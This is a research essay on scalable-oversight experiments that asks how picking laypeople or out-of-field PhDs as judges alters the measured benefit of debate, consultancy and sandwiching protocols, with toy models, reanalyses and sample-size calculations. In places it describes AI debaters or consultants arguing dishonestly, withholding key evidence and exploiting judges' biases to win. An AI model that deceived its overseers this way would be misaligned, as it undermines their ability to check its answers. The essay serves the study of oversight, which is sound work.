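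Training in probability and working in teams that shared information also made forecasts more accurate. The researchers assigned forecasters to these conditions at random, so the evidence for these benefits is stronger than the evidence for the links with traits. Forecasters who took longer over a question and revised their forecasts more often also did better. A researcher who can't afford PhDs might get some of the same benefit by training laypeople and giving them more time.

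### How closely these tasks resemble oversight

None of these predictors is certain to carry over to AI oversight, but some of the tasks are much closer to it than others.

| Task | What people judge | Do they have someone else's reasoning to check? | Do they hear an opposing case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning a chatbot | An AI's answer to a question in an unfamiliar field | Yes | Half of them did |
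| Reviewing an AI's plan | Whether a plan and the resulting text contain an error | Partly, since the plan lists steps but gives few reasons | No |
| Mock trial | Expert testimony and other evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Judging headlines | Whether a single claim is true | No | No |
| Forecasting | How likely an event is | Mainly in the teams | Sometimes, from teammates |

The chatbot experiment is the closest match to an oversight experiment, since people judged an AI's answers in fields they mostly didn't know, and the researchers knew which answers were right. But its accuracy scores are the least reliable. The link it found between numeracy and accuracy is too uncertain to base hiring on, though it is worth testing again with more questions per person.

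Reviewing a plan is also a fairly close match, although most participants could understand the writing tasks without specialist knowledge. The mock trial is more like debate, because jurors hear both sides, and it best supports the idea that education helps people follow technical arguments.

Studies of headlines provide by far the most data, but judging a headline is much less like overseeing an AI. A headline gives no reasons, so people have to rely on how plausible it sounds and what they already know. They also did better when they could see which outlet had published it (0.44), so part of their skill lay in knowing which sources to trust. That skill is little help to an overseer who must decide whether to believe one particular answer from an AI that is usually right.

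## Why would the choice of pool change a protocol's measured success?

A protocol may seem to work better with PhDs from other fields than with laypeople because the PhDs already know more of the answers, or because they follow arguments better. It may also seem to work worse because they have less room to improve. All three effects can occur in one experiment, and overall accuracy doesn't show which of them produced the result. Small models with invented numbers help separate the effects.

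### Knowing answers that the AI gets wrong

Suppose a judge gives their own answer when they know it and defers to the AI otherwise. If k is the share of answers the judge knows and m is the AI's accuracy on the remaining questions, then:

judge's accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

Suppose people answer the questions they know and accept the AI's answer on the rest, where the AI is right 75% of the time. A layperson who knows 10% of the answers will score 77.5%, and a PhD who knows 40% will score 85%. Both outperform the AI, the PhD by a wide margin, even though neither has evaluated any arguments. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the protocol helps people catch the AI's mistakes.

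The judge's knowledge raises the score only on questions the AI gets wrong. The judge's accuracy equals the AI's overall accuracy plus the share of all questions that the judge knows and the AI gets wrong. In this table, the AI's overall accuracy is always 75%.

| What the judge knows | AI's accuracy on the rest | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the answers, unrelated to what the AI knows | 75% | 77.5% |
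| 40% of the answers, unrelated to what the AI knows | 75% | 85% |
| 40% of the answers, all of which the AI also knows | 58.3% | 75% |
| 10% of the answers, none of which the AI knows | 83.3% | 85% |

A PhD who knows 40% of the answers adds nothing if the AI learned the same answers from the same textbooks, while a layperson who knows 10% that the AI doesn't know adds 10 points. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives limits on what such teams can achieve, and therefore includes the correlation between human and AI errors among its basic quantities.

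In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often laypeople are right when an AI is wrong. They asked more than 420 people from Prolific to answer questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, while a majority vote of the people was correct on 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

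Anyone who could identify all of those questions could have combined the answers to get about 78% right. The best rule Xu and colleagues found for choosing between the two answers, based on how confident the people and the AI were, got only 69.3%. The formula above assumes that judges know exactly when to trust themselves, which is much harder than sometimes being right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have produced quite different results, especially on the specialist questions. They didn't test PhDs from other fields, who might fall anywhere between the two groups.

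Misplaced confidence can cancel out a PhD's extra knowledge. Suppose the PhD who knows 40% of the answers is also sure of another 10% but wrong about all of them. The PhD then defers on only half the questions and gets 75% of those right, for a total score of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 77.5%. The layperson who knows 10% and is never wrongly sure gets the same score.

The advantage of knowing more also shrinks as AI improves. If the AI were right on 95% of the remaining questions, the layperson would score 95.5% and the PhD, without the false beliefs, would score 97%. The difference between the pools would fall from 7.5 points to 1.5.

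### Signs of this in the first sandwiching experiment

Recchia and colleagues suspected that participants in the first sandwiching experiment had beaten the AI partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to it on the rest. People who do this send no messages when they know the answer and perhaps one when they don't, while checking an AI's reasoning usually takes more.

The reanalysis covered the data Bowman and colleagues had collected with the AI's help. On the MMLU exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong (p = 0.013). They were also less likely to be right if they sent more than one message, or if they restarted the conversation, a recommended way to catch contradictions. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

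The published scores closely fit this explanation. Someone who knows a share k of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so the participants' unassisted accuracy of 57.2% implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. The AI alone also scored 57.2%. If its mistakes were unrelated to what the participants knew, participants who answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the 75.4% they scored with the AI's help.

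At the AI's best accuracy, 65.6%, the same strategy would have given about 80%. Participants could therefore have reached the MMLU result without evaluating any of the AI's arguments, and a pool with more general knowledge would probably have scored higher even if it judged the arguments no better.

However, long conversations could coincide with low accuracy even if every message helped, because people tend to ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong. Participants also sent an average of 4.5 messages on the questions they got right. That is more than they would need to look up the AI's answer and defer to it, so some of them were probably doing more than that.

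Recchia and colleagues caution that their explanation doesn't account for the timed reading questions from QuALITY. Participants sent about 4.5 messages on these questions whether they were right or wrong, and the second set of data showed no significant difference either. Participants may have combined their own skills with the AI's, since five minutes is too short to read the whole story but long enough to check a quotation in it. Bowman and colleagues report that some asked the AI to quote the passage that contained the answer, and others searched the story for words the AI had mentioned.

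The formula would still have predicted a QuALITY score between 72% and 77%, depending on which of the AI's scores one uses, and the participants scored 76.8%. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about what people did.

For their own experiment with crowdworkers, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer, so that prior knowledge would help little. The crowdworkers' initial accuracy on the two-option questions was 55%, which implies that they knew about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had used that knowledge perfectly and deferred on every other question, they would have scored 77.5%, but they scored 71%.

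Researchers can also mistake knowledge for skill at judging debates. In experiments by Joshua Engels and colleagues in 2025, more capable AI judges picked the right side more often, while making the debaters more capable had no effect. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions were equally hard throughout, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers. If PhDs outperformed laypeople as debate judges, it might be for the same reason.

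### Following an argument

A judge with no useful prior knowledge may still be able to check an argument they could never have thought of, by asking whether it contradicts itself and whether it agrees with facts they can look up. Irving and Askell expect debate to help such a judge, because an honest debater can point out where to look. But a debater who has learned to win would exploit a judge's strong biases, which may lead the judge to accept misleading evidence and then reject a good explanation of what is wrong with it.

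Debate has been described as an amplifier that makes strong judges better and weak judges worse. If so, debate should help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. A debate protocol could then make PhDs more accurate and laypeople less accurate, or both groups could fall on the same side of the threshold.

Irving and Askell warn that this is only intuition. The range of abilities between clear success and clear failure could be very wide. The threshold could also differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many.

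In one informal trial, a layperson judged a debate between two experts about whether two classes of problems in theoretical computer science are probably equal. The layperson chose the dishonest debater because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second trial, the experimenters fixed this by letting a judge ask questions throughout. A PhD in a nearby field might not have needed to ask, so a fixed transcript, which allows no questions, could put laypeople at a greater disadvantage than a live debate would.

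A small model shows what a judge needs in order to benefit. An AI answers a two-option question, and a critic always objects. The objection is valid when the AI is wrong and invalid when it is right. Let d be the rate at which the judge accepts valid objections, and f the rate at which the judge accepts invalid ones. If the AI is right half the time and the judge relies only on the objection, then:

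accuracy = (d + 1 − f) ÷ 2

Here are three invented judges:

| Judge | Accuracy alone | Valid objections accepted (d) | Invalid objections accepted (f) | Accuracy with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-field PhD | 60% | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| First layperson | 50% | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Second layperson | 50% | 50% | 60% | 45% |

The second layperson finds invalid objections more convincing than valid ones, perhaps because the invalid ones sound simpler, and so is less accurate than a coin toss. An experiment with only the PhD would make the protocol look excellent. But a doctorate doesn't guarantee these rates, and some laypeople will have a higher d and a lower f than some PhDs.

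The critic helps only if d − f is greater than twice the judge's unaided accuracy minus 1. A judge who scores 50% alone benefits from any positive difference. A judge who scores 60% alone needs a difference of more than 20 points, so a PhD with the first layperson's d and f would drop from 60% to 55%. In this model, the threshold is higher for judges who know more because they lose more by relying on the critic instead of their own knowledge, though a sensible judge would use both.

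When the AI is usually right, judges also need to score higher than they would by always deferring to it, which is harder. If the AI is right on a share p of the questions, a judge outperforms it only if d ÷ f is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). An AI that is right 75% of the time requires a ratio above 3, and one that is right 95% of the time requires a ratio above 19. The crowdworkers who questioned a chatbot had no critic, but we can treat each rejection of its answer as an accepted objection. They rejected 37.5% of its wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.1. Because this ratio was below 3, they scored below the chatbot's 75% even though they could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

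*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a similar arrangement with AI judges, using code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. Adding a critic improved on consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairs of models, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and debate had no effect. The judges in those pairs also checked much less once a critic was involved, treating what it said as testimony.

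A judge who accepts objections without checking them will have similar values of d and f, whatever their general ability. If people behave the same way, a layperson who checks each claim could benefit more than a PhD who trusts a fluent critic. The other condition also matters, because a critic good enough to help laypeople may not help PhDs who already judge answers as well as it does.

The judge's ability can change which protocol looks best. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. With the weakest AI judge, the collaborative protocol outperformed debate by 6.3% on average. With two stronger judges, it did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed conclusion than to decide between two sophisticated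 arguments.

These figures come from one pair of consultants, because a second pair showed no significant variation in judge ability. The weakest judge may also have gained by deferring to the consultants wherever they agreed. But if people show the same pattern, researchers who test only on PhDs could reject the protocol that works best for laypeople.

### Room to improve

A judge who scores high alone can't gain much from any protocol. Suppose experts answer 90% of the questions correctly and two pools use the same protocol:

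| | Laypeople | Out-of-field PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 40% | 70% |
| Assisted accuracy | 60% | 82% |
| Gain in points | 20 | 12 |
| Largest gain possible without beating the experts | 50 | 20 |
| Gap recovered | 40% | 60% |

The protocol looks better with laypeople when judged by the gain in points, and better with PhDs when judged by gap recovered. Neither measure is always right. The gain in points measures how many more correct verdicts a developer would get from a given pool, and gap recovered measures how close the protocol brings that pool to the experts.

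Gap recovered becomes unstable when a pool's accuracy is already close to the experts'. If experts score 90%, each extra point of accuracy adds 20 percentage points to gap recovered for people who score 85% alone, but only 2 for people who score 40%. A few lucky answers could therefore make a protocol look excellent with PhDs. A small error in the estimate of expert accuracy would also affect the PhDs' result more than the laypeople's.

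The reversal can occur in real data. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges' scores rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and those of the AI judge GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. The humans gained almost three times as many points, but if experts would score 100%, the humans closed 28% of their gap to experts and GPT-5.2 closed 37% of its gap. The human and AI judges worked under somewhat different conditions, so this comparison illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show which judges better.

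A protocol that helps judges with low starting scores can also harm those who start high. Suppose a protocol corrects half of the answers that a judge would have got wrong, but misleads the judge on a tenth of those they would have got right. Laypeople who start at 40% gain 30 points and lose 4, so they end at 66%. PhDs who start at 70% gain 15 and lose 7, ending at 78%. People who start at 90% gain 5 and lose 9, ending at 86%. The protocol corrects and misleads at the same rates in every group, but it lowers the score of anyone who starts above about 83%.

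Effort, like knowledge, can change the starting score. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, seeing the AI's evidence added 6 points to raters' accuracy on difficult sentences. When another set of raters could earn a bonus for accuracy, those without evidence scored 68.9% and those with it scored 72.4%, a difference of 3.5 points that was not statistically significant. The smaller benefit could be due to chance, or the bonus may have led people to search more carefully on their own. Out-of-field PhDs who make more effort from the start might show a similarly small benefit.

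The more practised raters got no benefit from the evidence, even though they still misjudged about a quarter of the difficult sentences and so had room to improve. They may have been able to find the same evidence themselves.

### Results that would separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to report unassisted accuracy for each question, and assisted accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. Suppose two judges each score 80% with help from an AI that is right 75% of the time. One judge knows 20% of the answers and defers to the AI on the rest, while the other knows none of the answers but is good at weighing objections.

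| Accuracy | Answers or defers | Weighs objections |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 50% |
| With the AI, all questions | 80% | 80% |
| With the AI, when it is right | 100% | 85% |
| With the AI, when it is wrong | 20% | 65% |
| With the AI, when it is wrong and the judge was too at first | 0% | 65% |

The last row is the most informative because a judge who correctly answers a question that both they and the AI had first got wrong can't have done so from prior knowledge. If PhDs do better than laypeople on those questions, they are probably better at using the protocol, although some of their successes may be luck.

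Splitting the results by whether the AI was right can reveal a benefit that doesn't show in the overall score. In the chatbot experiment, reading arguments for both options made no significant difference overall (73% against 69%). But Recchia and colleagues found that crowdworkers who read both arguments did significantly better on the questions the chatbot got wrong (p < 0.001). The chatbot got only one question in four wrong, so even a large benefit on those questions had a small effect on the average. They hadn't planned this comparison, which makes the result less certain. Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit with AI judges, but their judges also did worse when the AI was right.

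Splitting results by whether the AI was right can also show that an apparent success is mostly deference. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it had little confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from the minority of questions that people could get right by following the AI's first choice.

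Asking each judge for an unassisted answer before the protocol begins may change how the judge behaves. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on an AI if they had to commit to an answer first. Experimenters can avoid this problem by getting the unassisted answers from other people in the same pool. But those answers show only how hard each question is for the pool, not what a particular judge knew.

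Researchers need many questions that the AI gets wrong to compare the two pools. If laypeople catch 50% of the AI's errors and PhDs catch 60%, a researcher needs about 390 judgments of wrong answers from each pool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every judgment is independent. That means collecting about 1,550 judgments per pool in total if the AI is right 75% of the time, and about 7,750 if it is right 95% of the time.

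## Does the same protocol give different results with different judges?

Researchers have tested debate with more kinds of judge than any other oversight protocol. Its measured benefit ranges from zero to 28 percentage points. But the studies also differ in their questions, their debaters and what the judges could see. None compares out-of-field PhDs with laypeople.

### Judges who could read the story

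Two experiments from 2022 found no benefit from debate. In both, people wrote the arguments, and the questions were hard ones from QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that the first sandwiching experiment also used.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used 194 workers from Mechanical Turk. To qualify, workers needed a 98% approval rating, at least 5,000 completed tasks and a score above 90% on a reading test. Of the 400 people who took the test, 249 scored that high. Workers earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for each correct answer, or about $16 an hour at 65% accuracy.

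The workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They saw either the story alone, the story with short quotations that the writers had picked to support each answer, or the story with both the quotations and a written argument for each answer. Accuracy was roughly 67% with the story alone and 73% with the quotations, and adding the arguments did not raise it further (71%). Of 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after some of them proved misleading.

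The writers in that experiment hadn't seen each other's arguments, so they couldn't rebut them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and chose the judges more carefully. They hired 32 of 144 applicants on Upwork, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. A judge gained $0.60 for a confident right answer, lost $0.60 for a confident wrong one, and could decline to answer.

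These judges had five minutes per judgment. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage guessing, more judges declined to answer and the figures fell to 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Judges who couldn't read the story

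The results improved when researchers hid the story from the judges. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people who worked at New York University to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, but a leaderboard ranked them by the probability they gave to the correct answers.

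Judges saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. They could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Almost all of them started with a probability close to 50%. With human debaters, they were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy.

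Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a site that finds annotators by referral. After a training phase they kept 21, based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, without using the answer key. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and for each argument a program picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

These judges scored 60% from the question alone, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. They were equally accurate whether they read a fixed transcript or questioned the debaters. A live debate may still help judges who misunderstand a question, as happened in Irving and Askell's informal trial. Khan's judges had practised for weeks, so they may rarely have misunderstood the questions.

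### Laypeople judging claims about the real world

Two more recent studies used ordinary Prolific participants and claims about the world, so the judges could have relevant knowledge or mistaken beliefs.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed specific claims, such as whether cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Both AI debaters were GPT-4o and could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, but the judges could not open them.

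Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges had therefore already practised on similar claims. They started only two points higher, so they probably didn't know many more answers, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of debate's 10-point lead could therefore come from the judges rather than the protocol.

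Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics that few people know well. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Participants needed English as a first language and a 95% approval rating, and they could not look anything up. After removing people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, the researchers had 507 participants split among five experiments, with 92 in ordinary debate and 80 in consultancy. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy.

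Each person judged one question before and after reading the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The final accuracies differ by about 9 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong (35%) and misled 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%). If the debate group had started at 51.3% and changed its answers at the same rates, it would have ended at about 63%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. Consultancy corrected 41% of the people who started out wrong but misled 44% of those who started out right. The fact that debate misled few people is better evidence for it than the rise in overall accuracy.

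### Do abler judges explain the better results?

| Study | Judges | How the researchers chose them | What judges could see besides the arguments | Comparison condition | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 crowdworkers | Reading test | Story for 90 seconds, quotations | About 73%, no arguments | About 71% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 freelancers | Applications, then a pilot | Story for 5 minutes, quotations | 74.8%, no arguments | 72.2% |
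| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 students and researchers | Mostly from a debate team | Quotations only | 74%, consultancy | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | The same group | The same | Quotations only | 80%, consultancy | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 annotators | Agreement and explanations | Quotations only | 78%, consultancy | 88% |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI models | Weaker than the debaters | Depended on the task | Consultancy, lower than debate on every task | Not a single figure |
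| Rahman and colleagues | 68 laypeople, 51 of them in the debates | Beliefs, then quality of work | Nothing from the cited sources | 61.4% before, 60.0% after consultancy | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 80 laypeople for consultancy, 92 for debate | Language, approval rating, attention | Nothing | 51.3% before, 48.8% after consultancy | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Judges' ability doesn't fully explain when debate helps. Debate didn't help crowdworkers in 2022, but it helped student debaters in 2023 and trained annotators in 2024, which suggests that it needs able judges. However, debate didn't help the 16 freelancers in the two-round experiment, who had also passed a demanding selection process, and it did help ordinary Prolific participants in 2026.

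The results with human and AI debaters at New York University also count against this explanation, though this evidence is weaker than it looks. The judges came from the same group, yet debate's 10-point lead over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of humans. If we treat the 413 judgments as independent, the 12-point change in debate's lead has a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 28 points. The researchers also added the consultancy and AI conditions partway through the study, and the participants changed over time.

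At least four other differences between the studies could have produced the pattern.

**Hidden texts.** Judges who can search a story already get about three-quarters of the questions right, while judges who can't see it start at 50% or 60%. A debate over a hidden story can therefore raise accuracy more, and it gives judges evidence they can't get any other way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* infers that some of debate's success in these experiments came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. The one-round experiment supports this, since quotations helped its judges but arguments didn't.

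But quotations can't be the whole explanation. Human consultants at New York University quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters against 362), but their judges still did worse. In a debate, an opponent can quote the passage that a dishonest consultant would leave out. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

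**Debate length.** A longer debate gives each side more chances to expose errors. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before any rebuttal. But a second round made no difference in Parrish and colleagues' experiments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, since a single independent critique supplied most of the benefit. Length is therefore probably the least important of the four.

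**Debater strength.** In experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy can therefore grow even if the judges stay the same. Debater strength would also explain the results with GPT-4 at New York University. GPT-4 debated poorly, repeating quotations and seldom answering its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing as a consultant arguing for a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when the consultant was a person.

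The AI debaters of 2026 argue far better than GPT-4 did, so older results with human debaters may be a better guide to current systems than older results with AI debaters. But skilled AI debaters may be better at defending falsehoods too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones. Its participants heard only one side, so adding an opponent might restore the advantage.

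Judges' prior beliefs affect how many of them start out wrong and how easily they change their minds. In the hidden-story experiments, judges had almost no opinion about the answer beforehand. Rahman's participants had strong views about COVID-19, and Carro's had weak ones about unfamiliar science. In Carro's debate group, the share of correct answers rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a false general belief about the topic, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one.

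A judge's confidence also matters. In the 2026 study of AI persuaders, true and false arguments were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their answer, while people already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. That could favour out-of-field PhDs, who may be sure of more relevant facts. But 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence protects people from being misled only when they have good reason for it.

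### The same debates with different AI judges

With AI judges, researchers can easily hold everything but the judge constant by giving the same transcripts to different models. Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable of the three, was the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill. The story was hidden from the judges, so prior knowledge can't have helped much. This is the best evidence that the judge alone can change the result of a debate.

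However, debate's advantage over consultancy can be smaller with a more capable judge. In the same study, debate raised the accuracy of both people and AI judges by 28 points compared with answering from the question alone. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and 6 points for AI judges. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 10 points with people and 22 points with the AI judges, which were less accurate. The people and the models judged somewhat different sets of questions, which may explain part of the difference.

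Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random, but it beat letting the judge answer directly much less consistently. Carro and colleagues summarise these results as showing that debate offered little benefit without hidden information, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The failure with much weaker judges fits the conjecture that debate needs judges above some threshold of ability, but the failure with the same model as judge and debater does not.

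Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to several AI judges, without telling the models what to believe:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy, but one improved and the other got worse. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, lost 25 points. A researcher who tested debate with only one of these judges could have called it helpful, useless or harmful, depending on the judge.

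Treating weak models as laypeople and strong ones as PhDs would be a mistake. The human participants started far below Gemma-3-4B but improved, while Gemma-3-4B got worse. Whether people or models judge better also depends on the task. People did better when a story was hidden from both, but the larger models did better on scientific facts, many of which they had probably seen in training.

Giving a model a person's identity doesn't make it judge like that person. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge as someone with the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each participant. These AI judges reached up to 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people they imitated. Their verdicts matched the people's 66.1% of the time, slightly less than when the model had no assigned identity (67.9%). Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even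 if their errors were unrelated. Telling a model that it has a doctorate in chemistry is therefore unlikely to show how a chemist would judge.

### A design that crosses pool with protocol

None of these experiments used the same protocol with both out-of-field PhDs and laypeople, and Carro and colleagues mention no such experiment in their review of earlier debate research. The closest study, by Rahman and colleagues, tested two protocols on two groups that differed in their beliefs.

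Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. But consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% in the mainstream group and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Final accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy in the mainstream group, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics. A study with only mainstream judges would have shown an advantage for debate about three times as large as a study with only sceptics.

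The same design would work for PhDs and laypeople. It needs four groups, with each pool using each protocol. In this invented example, debate helps both pools but helps the PhDs more:

| | Consultancy | Debate | Benefit of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Out-of-field PhDs | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The 10-point difference between debate's benefits in the two pools, which statisticians call an interaction, is evidence that the choice of pool affects the comparison between protocols. The PhDs' higher scores with both protocols wouldn't show this on their own. If debate had added 10 points in both pools, a researcher could have tested it on laypeople and reached the same conclusion about its benefit.

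The researcher would randomly assign people within each pool to protocols. Everyone would read the same transcripts on the same terms and be paid the same hourly rate, set high enough to attract PhDs even if laypeople would accept less. PhDs would not judge questions in or near their own field, and laypeople would skip questions where they have relevant experience.

The researcher would also measure how accurate each pool is without assistance, to separate knowledge from skill at judging debates. Nobody can assign doctorates at random, so the experiment would show whether the two pools respond differently but not whether doctoral training is the reason.

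### How many judges the design needs

An interaction is much harder to detect than the effect of a protocol. Suppose N people each give one yes-or-no judgment, half under each of two protocols, and accuracy is near 50%, where chance affects the results most. The standard error of the protocol's measured effect (the typical error due to chance) is then 1 ÷ √N.

To have an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the other 0.84 allows for bad luck in the sample. For an effect of 10 points, or 0.10:

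N = (2.8 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 780 people

Now suppose the researcher wants to know whether that effect differs by 10 points between two pools. Each pool contains only half the people, which multiplies the standard error of the effect within it by √2. Subtracting one uncertain effect from another multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The result is 2 ÷ √N, twice as large as before. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, halving it takes four times as many:

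N = (2 × 2.8 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 3,100 people

That means about 780 people in each of the four groups, with about 1,570 PhDs in total. Detecting a 5-point difference between the pools would require about 12,500 people in total. If accuracy were near 70% instead of 50%, these numbers would fall by about a sixth.

The existing studies are much smaller. In Rahman's study, the advantage of debate differed by 10.5 points between the two belief groups, but 896 sessions weren't enough to establish that the difference was real (p = 0.13). Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 people would be enough to find an interaction between protocol and prior belief, but they assumed an effect that is "medium" by a common convention in psychology. For yes-or-no judgments in a two-by-two design, that means the protocol's benefit would differ by 50 points between the two belief groups. The choice between PhDs and laypeople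 could have a far smaller effect than that and still matter a great deal.

Repeated judgments reduce the number of people. If each person judges m questions, luck averages out, but lasting differences between people don't. The number of people needed becomes

3,100 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) ÷ m

where ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, as it roughly did among the ten freelancers who answered questions without seeing an AI's answer, ρ is about 0.04.

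The researcher can save more by having every judge use both protocols on different questions. Each judge is then compared with themselves, and a judge who is good at everything raises both protocols' scores equally.

| Judgments per person | People needed if each uses one protocol | People needed if each uses both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | Not possible |
| 10 | 430 | 300 |
| 20 | 280 | 150 |
| 50 | 190 | 60 |

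The last column assumes that debate helps everyone within a pool equally. If its benefit varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, a study with 20 judgments per person would need about 180 people instead of 150.

Judges who use both protocols may carry habits from one to the other. Someone who has just read ten debates may start to imagine the missing opponent in a consultancy, which would make consultancy look better than it is. Researchers should therefore randomize the order, which Rahman and colleagues did not do. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by showing each person a single debate, but this required many more people. Practice could also affect the pools differently, so it is worth checking whether any difference between them lasts from the first few judgments to the last.

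The experiment also needs many questions. If everyone judged the same 20, one or two wrong answers that happen to appeal to laypeople could create a difference between the pools that wouldn't appear with other questions. Spreading the judgments over several hundred questions makes this much less likely and requires no extra judges.

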